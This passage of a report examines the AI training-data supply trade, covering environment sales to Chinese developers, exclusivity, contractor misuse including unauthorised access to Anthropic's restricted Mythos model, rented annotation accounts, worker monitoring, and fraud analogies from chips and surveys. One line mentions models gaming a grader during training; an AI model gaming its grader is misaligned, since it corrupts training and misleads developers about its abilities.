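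SemiAnalysis believed that environments from Surge played a large part in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Outsiders have no good way to test this because the developers haven't published what else changed between versions.

Demand also extends to sensitive subjects. Roko's Basilisk reported that suppliers' sales teams at a machine-learning conference in Seoul found that Tencent had a shopping list covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but its investigation did not establish that anyone had sold them to Chinese developers.

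### How several buyers get the benefit of the same work

Off-the-shelf products are the simplest case, because every buyer gets the same files. Forbes BiH describes them as especially profitable. Much of the revenue from custom work, by contrast, goes to the people who write the tasks.

A developer can also save on testing by buying what others have already chosen. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have bought exactly the products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, reasoning that those companies had already found the good ones. It cites a study in which the model's attempts at tasks took up more than 70% of the time in this stage of training, so avoiding bad environments could save a lot of time.

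To prevent this, the first buyer can pay for exclusivity. An exclusive price of four to five times the ordinary one makes sense as payment for lost sales. If a supplier could sell an environment to any number of developers for $100,000 each, with no cost for extra copies, an exclusive price of $450,000 would be worth accepting only if the supplier expected no more than four ordinary sales.

Six large Chinese developers give suppliers more potential customers. A supplier that sells to them has reason to charge more for exclusivity, or to refuse it on its most popular products. American developers may therefore pay more to keep their data exclusive, even if every supplier keeps its word.

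Exclusivity does not stop the supplier from reusing what it learned. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to stop models from gaming a grader, and the supplier can reuse each fix in the next customer's environment. Surge advertises this as an advantage, offering environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

A contract could forbid the supplier from using the same experts for a competitor, at least for a while. That would be expensive, because the supplier would have to either pay the experts to wait or find other ones. It would also be hard to enforce against experts who work as independent contractors for several data companies.

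None of this reporting identifies an exclusive dataset that a supplier resold. The closest is a line in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that describes off-the-shelf datasets as built for one developer and then resold. But the newsletter doesn't say the first developer had paid for exclusivity, and elsewhere it describes suppliers using methods from custom projects to make separate standard products. Chinese developers buying the same products as OpenAI is also consistent with ordinary non-exclusive sales.

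The lack of a proven case is only modestly reassuring, because the contracts are private and a buyer that got an exclusive dataset cheaply has no reason to report it. To prove that a supplier broke an exclusive contract, a developer would need the contract itself, a matching copy of the data in another company's hands, and evidence that the supplier had sold it. Finding the copy would no longer be enough after the Mercor breach, because a supplier could blame hackers. If the developer could examine only a competitor's finished model, it would first have to show that the model was trained on the data.

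### The dispute over the trade

Critics of the sales to China mostly object that the sales help a rival country, whether or not any customer loses out. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the New York Post that suppliers should have to choose between government contracts and helping Chinese companies that the Pentagon considers military. King (2026) reports in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* that none of the suppliers answered the newspaper's questions.

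McCaul's demand would affect at least two of the large suppliers, Surge and Mercor. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and Forbes reported that it supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon listed as a Chinese military company in 2025, a listing Tencent disputes. Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. In October, Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, called for closer scrutiny of such contractors and targeted limits on sales, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

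Dagher, writing in Lawfare, makes the most detailed proposal. A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, already stops companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. It rests on a 1977 law that lets the president restrict trade in a national emergency. But the rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it misses most of what AI data suppliers sell.

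Dagher wants the president to declare a new emergency and have the Justice Department extend the rule. Suppliers could not sell data to listed Chinese AI developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owned the customer and what it would train with the data. They would be liable if they ignored obvious signs that a customer was a front company.

Data is easy to copy and hard to stop at a border, but Dagher argues that checking the suppliers is practical because they have only a handful of large customers. He notes that chips get smuggled too. He also expects help from insiders, since an existing programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in such cases. This could work well for suppliers with tens of thousands of contractors if the contractors know who the customer is, but many may not, because project names often hide it.

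A more serious difficulty is the rule's scope. The 1977 law exempts "informational materials", and free-speech law protects publishing. To avoid both problems, Dagher would treat data made to a customer's specification as a service and regulate that, leaving out datasets available to the general public. But Forbes found that some of the contracts with Chinese developers were for off-the-shelf products, which are not made to any one customer's specification, so a supplier could argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. The Justice Department would have to write the definition carefully to include these products without covering ordinary publications.

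Mercor initially declined to comment to Forbes, and AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose customers. In December, the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. According to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

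Foody's figure is less than half of the one Forbes gave in August. Both could be right if they cover different periods, because 2% was the share for a single quarter. Foody's critics run companies that would gain if Mercor's American clients left. But The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor planned to open an Asian office in 2027 and look for more customers in the region, including Chinese developers.

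Sean Cai, a data consultant, defended the trade, telling Forbes that restrictions would hurt open-source AI in the United States because only the two or three richest developers could afford to build their own networks of experts. His argument holds only if suppliers need Chinese revenue to keep serving smaller American customers. That may be true of AfterQuery, which gets about half its revenue from China, but not of Mercor, which gets only 1% or 2% there.

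Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that this is normal commerce in which each side buys what the other does well: expert work from American companies and cheap, large-scale labelling from Chinese ones. That description is fair for non-exclusive products, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in keeping the trade open. The Chinese government seems more cautious about China's own data. Dagher cites reports that the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about restricting exports of their training data.

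A supplier can also refuse a buyer on its own initiative. Roko's Basilisk reports that Scale turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national-security grounds, while its competitors continued to sell. An American developer that wants the same restraint from its own suppliers can name in the contract the companies to which they may not sell its data. This might cost less than full exclusivity, since the supplier could still sell to the rest of its market.

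### Data that may belong to someone else

Some suppliers may also deliver material they had no right to sell. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that lawsuits against Mercor allege it trains clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it would refute them in court. As reported, the allegation does not establish that any particular file came from a worker's employer.

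The business model helps explain the risk. AI developers want to automate work at banks, law firms and consultancies, but those companies have little reason to hand over data that would help replace them. Foody has said that developers therefore hire their former employees. Mercor's experts can earn as much as $200 an hour by completing forms and writing reports that developers use to train their models, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, aggregoctt's repost of a TechCrunch article.

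Former employees can usually use the general skills they learned in a job. They usually can't hand over their employer's files, and many have signed agreements that also cover confidential information they remember. For example, a former banker writing a model answer on how to value a company can use a standard method, but probably can't copy the bank's own spreadsheet. Whether the banker can rebuild that spreadsheet from memory is less clear, and a court might have to decide.

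An expert who is paid per task can earn more by changing the names in an old report than by writing a new one. The supplier may never know, and the report could easily pass the developer's quality checks because a professional wrote it for a real client.

Here, unlike in cases of suspected resale, the developer holds the files. It can search them for confidentiality notices, real client names, company templates and the author details that office software stores in documents, and it can ask the expert for drafts. These checks will catch careless copying, but not a worker who retypes the text and invents new names. In that case, a promise of ownership in the contract would let the developer recover some of its losses from the supplier, but it would not remove the material from a model already trained on it.

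## Reported cases: contract staff who misuse access or hide who they are

Suppliers' workers often need to log in to a developer's systems. In April 2026, one such worker reportedly helped a group of outsiders use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It could find unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser, and write working attacks on them. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic offered the model to only about 50 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

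A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the same day and kept using it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели* reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use the company's models for that job. The group combined this person's access with a guess about where Anthropic hosted Mythos. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), the guess drew on information that hackers had taken from Mercor.

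Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that any access extended beyond that environment. It did not publicly confirm that a contractor was involved.

The rest comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but not of what they had done with it in the previous two weeks. The source said the group had avoided cyberattacks and tried harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Someone close to the group would have a reason to make its behaviour sound innocent. Anthropic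 could check the source's account against its records of the group's prompts, if it kept them.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so it is unclear when the access ended, whether the supplier knew what its worker was doing, or what happened to the worker. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* later reported that people in the White House suspected a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not identify that group or establish how it got in, and nothing in the report connects it to the Discord group.

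David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His worry is fair, but the leak reportedly came through a contractor working for Anthropic, so approving fewer companies might not have prevented it.

### Outside reviewers and users' conversations

Contractors can also misuse data that a developer deliberately shows them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Mercor organises the work through a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles, which puts two companies between OpenAI and the people reading the chats.

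The reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs each conversation through software that removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI acknowledges this filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. Reviewers also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows where the user lives. Together, a rare illness, an unusual job and the name of a small town could identify someone.

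Two users filed a proposed class action on 16 September, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). That number is plausible. If 500 reviewers each read five conversations an hour for 30 hours a week, they would review nearly 4 million a year.

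The lawsuit concerns what OpenAI told its users. OpenAI had hired the reviewers to read the chats, so they were not misusing their access. After Cox's article appeared, OpenAI pointed to a help page that says humans may review content to improve its models. The setting that permits this is on by default for individual accounts, and turning it off does not withdraw older chats, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have opted in.

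The filter may not help OpenAI much in European courts. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, concludes that OpenAI had a duty to inform users from the start. The help page might be enough, but a regulator would have to decide whether ordinary users could be expected to find it.

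None of these reports describes a reviewer who sold a conversation or tracked down the person who wrote it. However, Cox saw real users' prompts, so someone presumably showed them to an outsider. Showing chats to a journalist to expose a practice is very different from selling them, but the same access allows both. Criminals have bribed support agents at a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to get this kind of access.

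### Workers under someone else's name

A developer may also be wrong about who is using a contractor's account. The best-documented frauds of this kind involve North Koreans who take remote technology jobs to earn money for their government. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. According to the US Justice Department, the North Koreans used stolen identities, and Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States.

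A second Justice Department case shows how fraud against a supplier can also affect its client. Minh Phuong Vong, of Maryland, got a job with a Virginia technology company, which assigned him to a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration. He showed his own passport and driving licence in a video interview, then let a person in China do the work. At least 13 companies paid him more than $970,000 in total for work that others did. The Virginia company had checked the right person's documents, but that check could not establish who would do the work after he was hired.

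In June 2025, the department's prosecutors alleged that a participant in another North Korean scheme had opened files containing export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor. The contractor makes AI-powered equipment but does not develop large general-purpose models.

On annotation platforms, where workers write and grade training data, a stand-in can rent an account that has already passed the identity check. AlgorithmWatch investigated this market under assumed names for its report *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, pay according to local wages, so a European or American account is worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. The owner supplies the identity, the stand-in does the tasks from a poorer country, and they split the money. The stand-in hides their location by connecting through a home internet address in the owner's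 country.

The reporters advertised for a stand-in at 40% of the account's earnings. One applicant from Kenya said this was "not bad", but that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. One seller claimed that an account paid $35 an hour. At that rate, a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour and the owner $21 without doing the work.

It is hard to tell from this reporting how common such accounts are. One dealer said he prepared ten accounts a day and used a messaging group with about 1,000 members, but dealers have reason to exaggerate. Another took $100 from the reporters, asked for $50 more and never handed over an account. The reporters also began opening one account but stopped before uploading an identity document, so they did not test whether Outlier would have approved the account. Better evidence came from a worker in Nairobi, who showed the reporters images of an Italian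 account he had used, with dates and project names.

The stand-in may do good work. A skilled Kenyan could be as useful as a skilled Italian if the developer wanted someone to solve maths problems, but if it was paying for an Italian's judgement of which sentence sounds natural, it has received a cheaper substitute. In both cases, a person the developer can't identify is reading its confidential instructions.

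Shared control of accounts can also undermine a common quality check, in which developers give the same question to three people and keep the majority answer. Suppose each person is wrong 20% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If the three work independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If one person controls all three accounts and gives the same answer each time, the error rate stays at 20%, and the perfect agreement makes the data look better than it is. This is a realistic risk, since a coordinator in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

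### Padded hours

Workers paid by the hour can bill for time they didn't work. ChatGPT's reviewers reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. If 500 of them each billed for four hours a week they didn't work, OpenAI would overpay by at least $100,000 a week, and the ratings would still look normal.

The developer can look for padded hours by comparing workers who receive similar tasks at random. Suppose a task takes ten minutes on average, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the times vary, is also ten minutes. A worker who adds one minute to each task is hard to spot after 100 tasks, because chance alone would typically shift the average by about a minute. After 1,000 tasks, chance would typically shift it by only about 20 seconds, so an extra minute would stand out. But the comparison can't distinguish workers who pad their hours from honest workers who are slow.

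Paying by the task removes this incentive but encourages workers to rush. Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task. Sharing an account might make the target easier to reach, so the bonus could encourage identity fraud.

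Inaccurate timekeeping can also hurt workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate that 34% of the time people spend working on a platform is unpaid. A good record of hours could therefore protect the worker as well as the buyer, if the worker can see and dispute it.

### What monitoring would catch

Suppliers and developers can check who a worker is, limit what the worker's account can open, or record what the worker does.

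| Check | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents at sign-up | Someone using crude forgeries or an identity that doesn't match their face | Vong, who showed his own passport |
| Face checks during work | A stand-in on a rented account | A stand-in who can call the owner to the camera |
| Least access | A contractor trying to use Mythos without permission for that model | A reviewer copying chats they are supposed to read |
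| Prompt removal of accounts | A former contractor whose login still works | The contractor in the Mythos case, who was still employed |
| Access logs | Two weeks of unauthorised Mythos use | A reviewer photographing the screen with a phone |
| Time trackers | Hours billed with no activity | A stand-in who works the full hours |
| Screenshots | A second job open on the same computer | A second job on another computer |

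Least access means each account can open only what its user needs for the current job. If a contractor needs two models, the system should refuse requests for any other, even from someone who knows where to find it. The group reportedly succeeded with a contractor's access and a good guess, so the permissions were probably too broad. OpenAI could apply the same principle to its reviewers by leaving out the memory summary whenever they can judge a reply without it.

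Access logs record who used a system, when, and what they opened. They would have helped in the Mythos case only if someone had checked them, but a simple automatic alert could do this by comparing each account that used Mythos with the list of approved users and flagging any that weren't on it. The supplier may hold the login records while the developer holds the records of which model each person used, so the contract should give the developer access to the supplier's records.

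Logs can show that a reviewer opened 200 conversations and rated only 20, or searched for a particular name, but not that the reviewer memorised an address.

Quickly closing accounts limits the damage after discovery and keeps former workers from getting back in. It is less effective against rented accounts, because the person behind a blocked one can move to another. The coordinator with 40 blocked accounts was still asking the reporters for work.

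A face check repeated at unpredictable times addresses this more directly. Outlier combines identity checks with what it calls "real-time behavioral signals", but it did not tell AlgorithmWatch whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work. Some of its checks seem to work, since the coordinator said he couldn't tell why his accounts kept getting flagged, and a worker in Germany had noticed more bans.

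Even an accurate check can harm many honest workers on a large platform. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. If 2% of 900,000 accounts were rented, a face check that caught 80% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of honest workers would flag 14,400 rented accounts and 8,820 honest people. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had suspended their account for an alleged breach, had not paid the $20 to $30 they had already earned, and had given no proper response. The worker's report does not show whether Outlier was right to suspend the account. A platform that relies on automatic flags needs people to hear appeals, and should pay for accepted work while appeals are pending.

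### The workers' objection

Workers and privacy groups argue that suppliers collect far more than they need. By late April 2026, contractors had brought at least seven proposed or filed class actions against Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. One suit alleges that the company broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Mercor disputes the claims and says it complies with the law.

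The allegation about clients matters to any developer that wants to audit a supplier's staff. A developer might reasonably ask for screenshots to confirm that staff worked the hours it paid for. If the staff never agreed to the screenshots, the audit could put the supplier, and perhaps the developer, in breach of privacy law.

The privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor workers on Outlier and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based collective, found that someone could use the recorded data to reconstruct a video of the whole work session. noyb also objects to repeated face checks by an outside company, Persona. Four workers had asked Outlier for copies of their data, and according to the complaints, none received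 an answer.

Some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*. noyb says data from the trackers can be used for targeted advertising. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) points out that sending data to these companies does not prove they used it for advertising.

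Scale rejected the complaints as unfounded. According to the Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said workers were told about its practices and had to consent to them. Scale said it used standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It added that workers on certain projects choose to turn on a separate tool that records their time and screen activity, and that it doesn't sell workers' personal data.

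Scale has good reason to check workers' faces because there is a market in rented accounts, and dropping the checks would probably make fraud easier. Telling Facebook which page a worker has open seems much less likely to catch someone using another worker's account. Regulators could stop this sharing without weakening any of the checks a developer relies on.

EU law also weakens Scale's argument that workers consent to monitoring, because consent must be freely given and a worker who has to accept monitoring to get paid may have little real choice. Scale could still argue that it needs some checks to prevent fraud, but it would have to show that less intrusive ones wouldn't work. The British government has asked for views on whether workplace monitoring needs further regulation, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026).

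Monitoring records can also leak. Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that its breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Workers can't replace facial data the way they can replace a stolen password, and stolen identity documents could help someone else pose as them.

Screen captures that a supplier takes to monitor its workers may also contain the developer's secrets. Outlier's screen-monitoring terms of August 2026 provide for about one capture a minute on selected projects. Under those terms, the images may include private messages, and they would also show the worker's task. If 10,000 people worked 20 hours a week on these terms, the supplier would collect 12 million images a week, many of them showing a client's prompts or grading instructions. A developer could limit this by having the supplier capture only the work window and delete the images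 once it has settled the worker's pay. Keeping the images for 30 days instead of a year would leave about a twelfth as many for a hacker to steal.

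## Records from other supply arrangements

Much of the evidence on AI suppliers comes from journalists, securities filings and lawsuits that no court has decided. The records are better for some other supply arrangements, because prosecutors and congressional investigators could demand emails, invoices and test results. These records show how suppliers got past buyers' checks and, in most cases, how someone found out.

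### Counterfeit chips in military equipment

The US military keeps aircraft in service long after manufacturers have stopped making some of the chips inside them. Contractors that need replacements often buy from independent distributors, which promise new, authentic parts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) asked contractors what suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The contractors reported about 1,800 cases, involving more than a million parts supplied by more than 650 companies.

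The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), describes how counterfeiters took chips from discarded electronics, sanded off the markings, recoated the surface and printed new markings for a newer or better part. Resellers then made the chips hard to trace. The transistors in one Navy helicopter's night-vision system changed hands five times before they reached the company that built them into a filter. Raytheon, which supplied the system, learned about them from the committee's investigators.

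Other counterfeit parts were discovered because they failed. In November 2010, the cockpit display maker L-3 Display Systems found that the failure rate of a memory chip had more than tripled to 27%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-27J and C-130J Parts Linked to Counterfeit Mills*. The company had already installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 400 displays.

Before the sale of the counterfeit memory chips, L-3's distributor tested a sample of 18, but the Chinese supplier chose them. All 18 passed, and the supplier then sold more than 10,000 chips. Assuming the test reliably detects fakes, if half the chips were fake, all 18 chips in a random sample would have passed only about once in 260,000 tries. If only 5% were fake, all 18 would have passed about 40% of the time. An AI developer that judges a data supplier by a pilot batch also lets the supplier choose the sample.

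Contractors were slow to report suspected counterfeits. In December 2009, a part fell out of its socket in an ice detector on a Boeing patrol aircraft. The detector's manufacturer told Boeing the next month that the part was probably counterfeit, but Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had asked about it. The Pentagon's database for reporting counterfeits received only 271 reports from companies in 2009 and 2010. Even if each report concerned a different one of the committee's 1,800 cases, only 15% of those cases would have been reported.

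Contractors also had little financial reason to look harder. Replacing suspect chips in the computers of one missile system cost nearly $2.7 million, and the government paid. The committee wanted contractors to pay these costs, and some contractors already required this of their own suppliers. An AI developer can write the same rule into its contracts and add a deadline for reporting problems.

### Buying under a false name

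For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a company with an owner, employees and a website, and used it to join two online marketplaces for military-grade parts. Neither marketplace contacted the company's references.

GAO bought 16 parts, choosing among the sellers with the lowest prices. Twelve orders used real part numbers, and an independent laboratory judged all 12 parts to be suspected counterfeits. The other four used made-up part numbers, and sellers filled those orders too. GAO warned that such a sample can't show how common counterfeits are. Seeking rare parts at low prices probably led it to the worst sellers.

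The laboratory's tests varied widely in what they caught. All seven of the obsolete or rare parts with unaltered part numbers and dates failed an expert visual inspection, and six failed when the laboratory opened the casing and looked at the silicon. Only two failed a live X-ray, and all seven passed a test of how well they took solder. A used chip may also work at first, so testing whether it works gives little evidence of where it came from. Acceptance tests of training tasks likewise give little evidence of where the tasks came from.

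A developer could copy GAO's method by setting up a company with no visible link to itself and asking suppliers for environments like the exclusive ones it has paid for. Receiving its own environment would be very strong evidence of diversion. A refusal would be much weaker evidence that the supplier is honest, because a supplier that cheats may sell only to buyers it already knows.

A developer could adapt GAO's use of invented part numbers into a cheaper test of staffing suppliers by asking for people with three years' experience in a software package that doesn't exist. If an agency sends CVs in response, the agency or its candidates may be lying about that experience, or the agency may be forwarding CVs without reading them. The test can't distinguish a dishonest agency from a careless one, but a developer would want to know about either.

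### Fabricated survey responses

The case closest to AI data supply is a fraud by two market-research companies, Op4G and Slice, whose clients paid for survey answers from particular kinds of people, such as patients with a certain illness. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging eight people with selling invented answers (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*). At least three have since pleaded guilty, including Ryan Stoudt, a former sales executive at both companies.

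Stoudt's *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025) describes how, from about 2014, the conspirators recruited colleagues, friends and relatives to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. They called these recruits "ants" and gave each one an ID number and a spreadsheet of links. The companies paid the ants for each survey.

Clients did have checks, but the conspirators knew what they were.

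| Client's check | How the conspirators got past it |
|---|---|
| Discard surveys completed too quickly | Told ants how long to stay on each survey |
| Discard repeated surveys from one internet address | Told ants to hide their addresses with a VPN |
| Ask screening questions to exclude the wrong people | Sent ants the answers that would qualify them |
| Look for odd patterns in the results | Sometimes mixed invented answers with real ones |

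The last check is an inference, since the agreement doesn't give the conspirators' reason for mixing the data, which they called "scrambling the eggs". Mixing would make a batch look more normal, and if a client did call a few respondents, some of them would be real.

In March 2020, Stoudt emailed the group about a survey of people with psoriasis or a related form of arthritis who used a particular class of drugs. He had tried it and found it took two or three minutes rather than the expected five. The email also listed the mix of answers the group needed. Any recipient could have made up a plausible set of patients without knowing anything about psoriasis.

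The fraud lasted more than ten years. Emails and invoices indicate that invented answers helped generate about 90% of the two companies' revenue over the last six years, and the companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that included such answers. WZID's *Rye Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar Fraud Scheme* reports at least 64 victims, including Google and a children's hospital.

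Neither the indictment announcement nor Stoudt's agreement explains why the FBI began investigating. Some clients did not notice the fraud, including David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University who had first worked with Op4G more than a decade earlier. He learned of it when a colleague sent him the Justice Department's press release. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that a University of Chicago team had used Op4G to collect data from 3,200 people for two studies. More than a year after the indictment, the university said only that it would make any appropriate corrections.

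A developer that has trained a model on fabricated data may have to retrain it, and must first work out which examples were fabricated. This is easier if the developer has recorded which supplier and which worker produced each example.

Op4G's clients checked the answers and the internet connection, but the supplier could coach people to pass both checks. A check of the people themselves would have been harder to beat. A developer that buys tasks written by doctors could pick contributors at random, look up their medical licences, and call them using contact details it found independently. If 20% of the contributors were fake and the check always recognised them, checking 14 contributors would give a 96% chance of catching at least one fake. However, the supplier would have to reveal its workers' identities, which it may resist because the developer could then hire them directly.

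### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid an outside company, TaskUs, to answer customers' questions from a service centre in Indore, India. The TaskUs agents worked under their real identities, unlike the North Korean workers who take jobs under stolen names. Coinbase had given the agents access to customers' records for their work, and criminals paid some of them to copy the records.

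An amended complaint reported in Fortune (2025) alleges that one TaskUs employee began taking data in September 2024, a claim no court has ruled on. The thieves wanted the data so they could call customers, pose as Coinbase staff and trick them into handing over their cryptocurrency.

Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs* (2025) reports that the scheme was exposed in January 2025, when someone caught a TaskUs employee photographing her computer screen with her own phone. TaskUs investigated, found a second employee involved, and told Coinbase. If the complaint is right that the theft began in September, it had gone on for about four months.

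CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Coinbase had known of the breach since January but did not disclose it until mid-May. TaskUs, the supplier, seems to have told Coinbase promptly, and the delay came afterwards. A developer can be kept uninformed, as Coinbase's customers were, if a supplier investigates quietly before telling it.

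Checking access logs each day against the customers each agent had helped might have caught the theft sooner. The breach affected at least 69,461 customers. If two agents had copied these records over about 80 working days, each would have opened more than 400 a day, far more than a support agent could need. More agents were probably involved, since Coinbase referred to a group, but even ten would each have had to open nearly 90 a day on top of their real work. The check would not have caught an agent who photographed only the records of customers who had called in.

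Coinbase expected the breach to cost it $180 million to $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025). A bribe worth months of an agent's wages can be tiny compared with the total loss. A staffing company probably could not repay a loss of that size, so a promise of compensation gives the buyer limited protection. The same is probably true of contractors who can see a developer's training plans.

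### AI chips sent or rented to forbidden users

US export rules require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (CM Trade Law, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, confirmed that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries. An exporter therefore has to know who will receive the chips, and the buyer promises not to pass them on. A broken promise harms the US government rather than an AI developer, but both have the problem of checking on machines in someone else's building.

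Prosecutors have brought several cases over chips that buyers passed on to others. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025 and relied on false shipping papers. The department alleged that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

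Officials try to catch such schemes with end-use checks, in which an inspector visits the declared site to see whether the equipment is there. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find, while the real ones had already gone to China. If that is true, the inspectors counted the servers without checking that they worked. A developer that visits a data centre to count its GPUs could make the same mistake, and would do better to pick racks at random and have them run a job.

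Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, applicants for certain export licences must have an independent laboratory review every shipment before it leaves, to confirm what the chips can do. This removes the weakness in L-3's purchase, where the seller chose the sample. But a review before export can't show who uses the chips a year later.

Renting makes that even harder, because the chips never leave the declared site. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries. The pattern was visible in trade statistics, without anyone entering a data centre, because Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far beyond what their economies would suggest.

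The US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same limit applies to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

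The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work, and counts access through intermediaries. But a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would stay under the limit at each, and no single operator could see the total.

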